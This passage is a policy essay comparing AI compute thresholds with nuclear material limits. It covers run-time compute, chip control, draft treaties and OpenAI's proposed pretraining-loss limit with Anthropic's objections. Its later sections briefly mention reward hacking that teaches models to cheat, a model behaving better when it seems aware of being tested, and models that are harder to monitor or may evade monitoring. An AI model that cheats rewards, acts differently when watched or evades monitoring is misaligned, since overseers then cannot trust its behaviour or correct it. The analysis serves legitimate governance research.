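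Once a model is public, people can copy it, so a threshold can no longer contain it. Netscape's export limits failed in a similar way once people had copied the stronger browser abroad. Duties that a developer must meet before release can still work, but they have to be stricter than they would be for uranium, because one developer's mistake can give everyone the model.

### Compute at run time

The AI laws count the compute used to train a model, but users can improve its answers by using more compute when they run it. A reasoning model, for example, uses extra compute to write out many intermediate steps before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on advanced AI mostly assume developers improve models by scaling up initial training, just as companies were turning to reasoning at run time instead.

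A model with 100 billion parameters uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so generating 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations and generating a million takes about 2 × 10¹⁷. If the model generates a million tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000 before it answers a difficult question, it uses a thousand times as much compute on that question, but its training compute stays the same.

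Developers can add other improvements to a finished model, such as access to tools. Epoch AI lists an estimate that a single improvement made after the main training typically raises performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30 would. On that estimate, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶, although the EU would still count its training compute as half the EU threshold.

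A bomb uses up its uranium, whereas a trained model can do any number of jobs, and its owner can run many copies at once. The harm those copies could do depends partly on how many chips are available to run them. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A limit based on raw speed would have missed much of that growth.

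Governments could respond with a second threshold for running models. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access is an early version. But a customer can divide work among many providers, and an attack on a computer network may use the same chips in the same way as an ordinary programming job. Unless the regulator also knew what customers were doing, a run-time threshold would mostly identify large legitimate users.

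Defenders of training-compute thresholds can reply that run-time compute adds to a model's existing ability and rarely replaces it. A weak model may run for a very long time and still fail, and the user has to use the compute again for each new problem. If so, the developers with the largest training runs should usually still have the most capable models after everyone has added run-time compute. This is plausible, but a law that measures only training compute provides no way to identify the exceptions.

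### The missing harm model

HHS estimated that a gram of ricin could expose fewer than ten people to a median lethal dose by inhalation. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for 10²⁶ operations. Researchers can forecast fairly well how additional compute will improve a model's ability to predict text. They are much worse at forecasting which practical abilities will follow, and worse still at forecasting how many people someone will hurt with them.

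Part of the difficulty is that the harm a model can do depends on how people defend against it. An attack on Firefox stops working once people have installed the patch, so the same model could be dangerous one week and much less so the next, unlike a gram of ricin.

The proposals to halt or slow AI development show how much room this leaves for disagreement. Their caps differ by a factor of a thousand, as described below, and none of the proposals includes a calculation comparable to HHS's.

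Still, several older thresholds also lacked a casualty estimate. EPA ranked chemicals by toxicity without estimating how many people a 100-pound spill would hurt. That was acceptable because an operator who exceeded the threshold only had to report the spill. Similarly, the lack of a harm estimate is a small problem for a compute threshold that requires a developer to send a notice or publish test results. It is a serious problem for a threshold that bans training, since the developer can reasonably ask what would happen just above it. Without a harm estimate, nobody can claim that a model is safe because it falls below the threshold.

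### Chips and data centers

AI hardware resembles nuclear material more than AI models do, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A government that wants to know who could train a very large model can start with a short list of data centers.

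Large training runs are also hard to hide. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 H100s need 150 to 200 megawatts, and a company has to arrange that much power in advance.

Chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like uranium itself. Separative work measures how much enrichment a set of centrifuges has done, and training compute measures how much arithmetic a set of chips has done. Both kinds of machine have legitimate uses that look the same from outside as illegitimate ones, so inspectors need to know what the machines are producing as well as how many there are.

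The comparison breaks down over time, because falling compute requirements make a physical limit harder to enforce. In the tenfold example, the 2026 model needs 150 to 200 megawatts for a month, while its 2028 equivalent needs less than 2 megawatts. Better software can't shrink an enrichment plant a hundredfold in two years. Chips also get past export controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

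Defenders accept that physical control would weaken but argue that a few years could still be valuable. The Iran deal also had time limits. Its negotiators wanted a year's warning and judged the deal's limits by whether other governments would have time to respond.

### Treaty proposals with compute limits

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to adapt nuclear-style limits to AI. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring. Countries would also have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility.

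The limits on training and on chips support each other. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s, the largest cluster permitted without monitoring, would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations but five years to reach 10²⁴. A developer with one such cluster could therefore do small experiments but could not secretly complete a prohibited run in a useful amount of time. The Iran deal combined a cap on enrichment with a limit on working centrifuges for much the same reason.

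The draft treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better algorithms would otherwise make the caps useless. This is logical but would be very hard to enforce. The United States could not keep encryption code from spreading, and a useful idea about training may be short enough to remember. The main cap is also severe. At less than a third of the compute DeepSeek used for V3, it would prohibit repeating runs that companies had completed before MIRI wrote the draft.

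Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a much higher training cap of 10²⁷ operations. It also proposes a run-time cap of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100s, to address some of what training totals miss. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI suggest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They chose a low number because they don't know where the danger begins.

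No government has adopted any of these caps. The people who proposed them use caution to make up for missing knowledge, as Hafstad did when he was unsure about 20 percent uranium and added a mass limit. But Hafstad could ask a weapons laboratory which materials were unsuitable for a bomb, and people drafting AI treaties have nobody comparable to ask.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

If compute is an unreliable proxy for a model's ability, regulators might do better to measure ability directly. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed doing this with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

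A language model gives each possible next token a probability. To test it, researchers take text that the model has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N),

where the p's are those probabilities and N is the number of tokens. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens of a four-token sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is 256^(1/4), or 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect guesser would score 1.

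Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that predicting text and compressing it are equivalent tasks, and that most of what AI systems can do comes from training a good compressor on a very large body of data. Developers measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards for success, comes later.

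A limit on loss solves one of the main problems with compute thresholds, because it still applies if a developer finds an algorithm that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute. The developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning makes the model more useful and possibly more dangerous.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's best unreleased model in November had a loss of 0.732. At the recent pace, the company would reach 0.70 about two and a half months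 after that.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and stay within it until they achieve a specific advance in understanding and monitoring AI. That advance might be a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. The limit would then depend on how well people can supervise a model, so the threshold would be neither harm-based nor availability-based.

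In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea and said the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The number, the counting unit and the consequence, three of the five parts of a threshold rule, are therefore still missing or vague.

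Measuring per token would cause trouble immediately, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models each need 200 bits to encode the same passage. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 200, the first model scores 2 bits per token and the second scores 1. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's and would look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy, which is probably true because auditors could measure bits per character on a shared set of texts.

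It is hard to know which capabilities a model with a given loss will have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's comment on OpenAI's chart: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Perplexity measures something closer to ability than compute does, but it still doesn't show how much harm a model could cause.

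### Kaplan's objections

On December 4, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons it would make a poor limit.

Loss leaves out whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports the figures Kaplan used, which compare loss with an index that combines many benchmarks:

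| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different texts, so their figures are not comparable. Among OpenAI's models, a rule against loss below 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Total training compute at least includes the operations used for reinforcement learning.

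Kaplan also argues that developers could make a model's pretraining loss look worse at almost no cost. They could change how training ends or give the model an additional objective, then recover the lost performance during reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so they wouldn't complain. Making a finished model score worse on practical tests, by contrast, would mean selling a worse product or lying about it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be very capable. They think competent auditors would catch such an obvious trick, but might struggle to decide whether a company had changed its training method for an honest reason.

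Uranium is much harder to manipulate in this way. An operator who wants a lower enrichment reading has to dilute the uranium, which makes it less useful for a weapon and takes further work to reverse.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which could be more dangerous. A company may use thousands of practice environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests, misbehavior scores fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the pretrained models became stronger, but this is weak evidence because it covers only four models from one company. Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Stronger pretrained models can also solve more problems without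 writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. This is one of OpenAI's main worries.

The case about reinforcement learning is the most convincing of the three because it rests on OpenAI's own figures. It shows that loss is not enough by itself, and Pachocki had already proposed combining it with "other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Kaplan also supports a waiting period before a company uses a new model for its own research. This would not require a capability number, but someone would have to define which models are new enough to need it.

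In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly argues that the share of development work done by AI and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. Both are harder to measure than loss, and a company could report them in its own favor.

Larsen and colleagues favor a perplexity limit despite its faults, if a reasonable third party administers it. They think correcting an existing standard would be easier than creating one later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force. When it ended, or if a company broke it or someone stole the research, models could improve very quickly. The Iran negotiators dealt with a similar build-up by limiting the stock of enriched uranium. Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on pretraining algorithms, but while inspectors can weigh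 a cylinder of uranium, they have no comparable way to measure what a company's researchers have learned.

In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman favors capping the compute that companies may use rather than restricting particular models. A cap would slow both the experiments that produce better algorithms and the training runs that use them. It would also let regulators go back to counting chips, which they can at least find and inspect.
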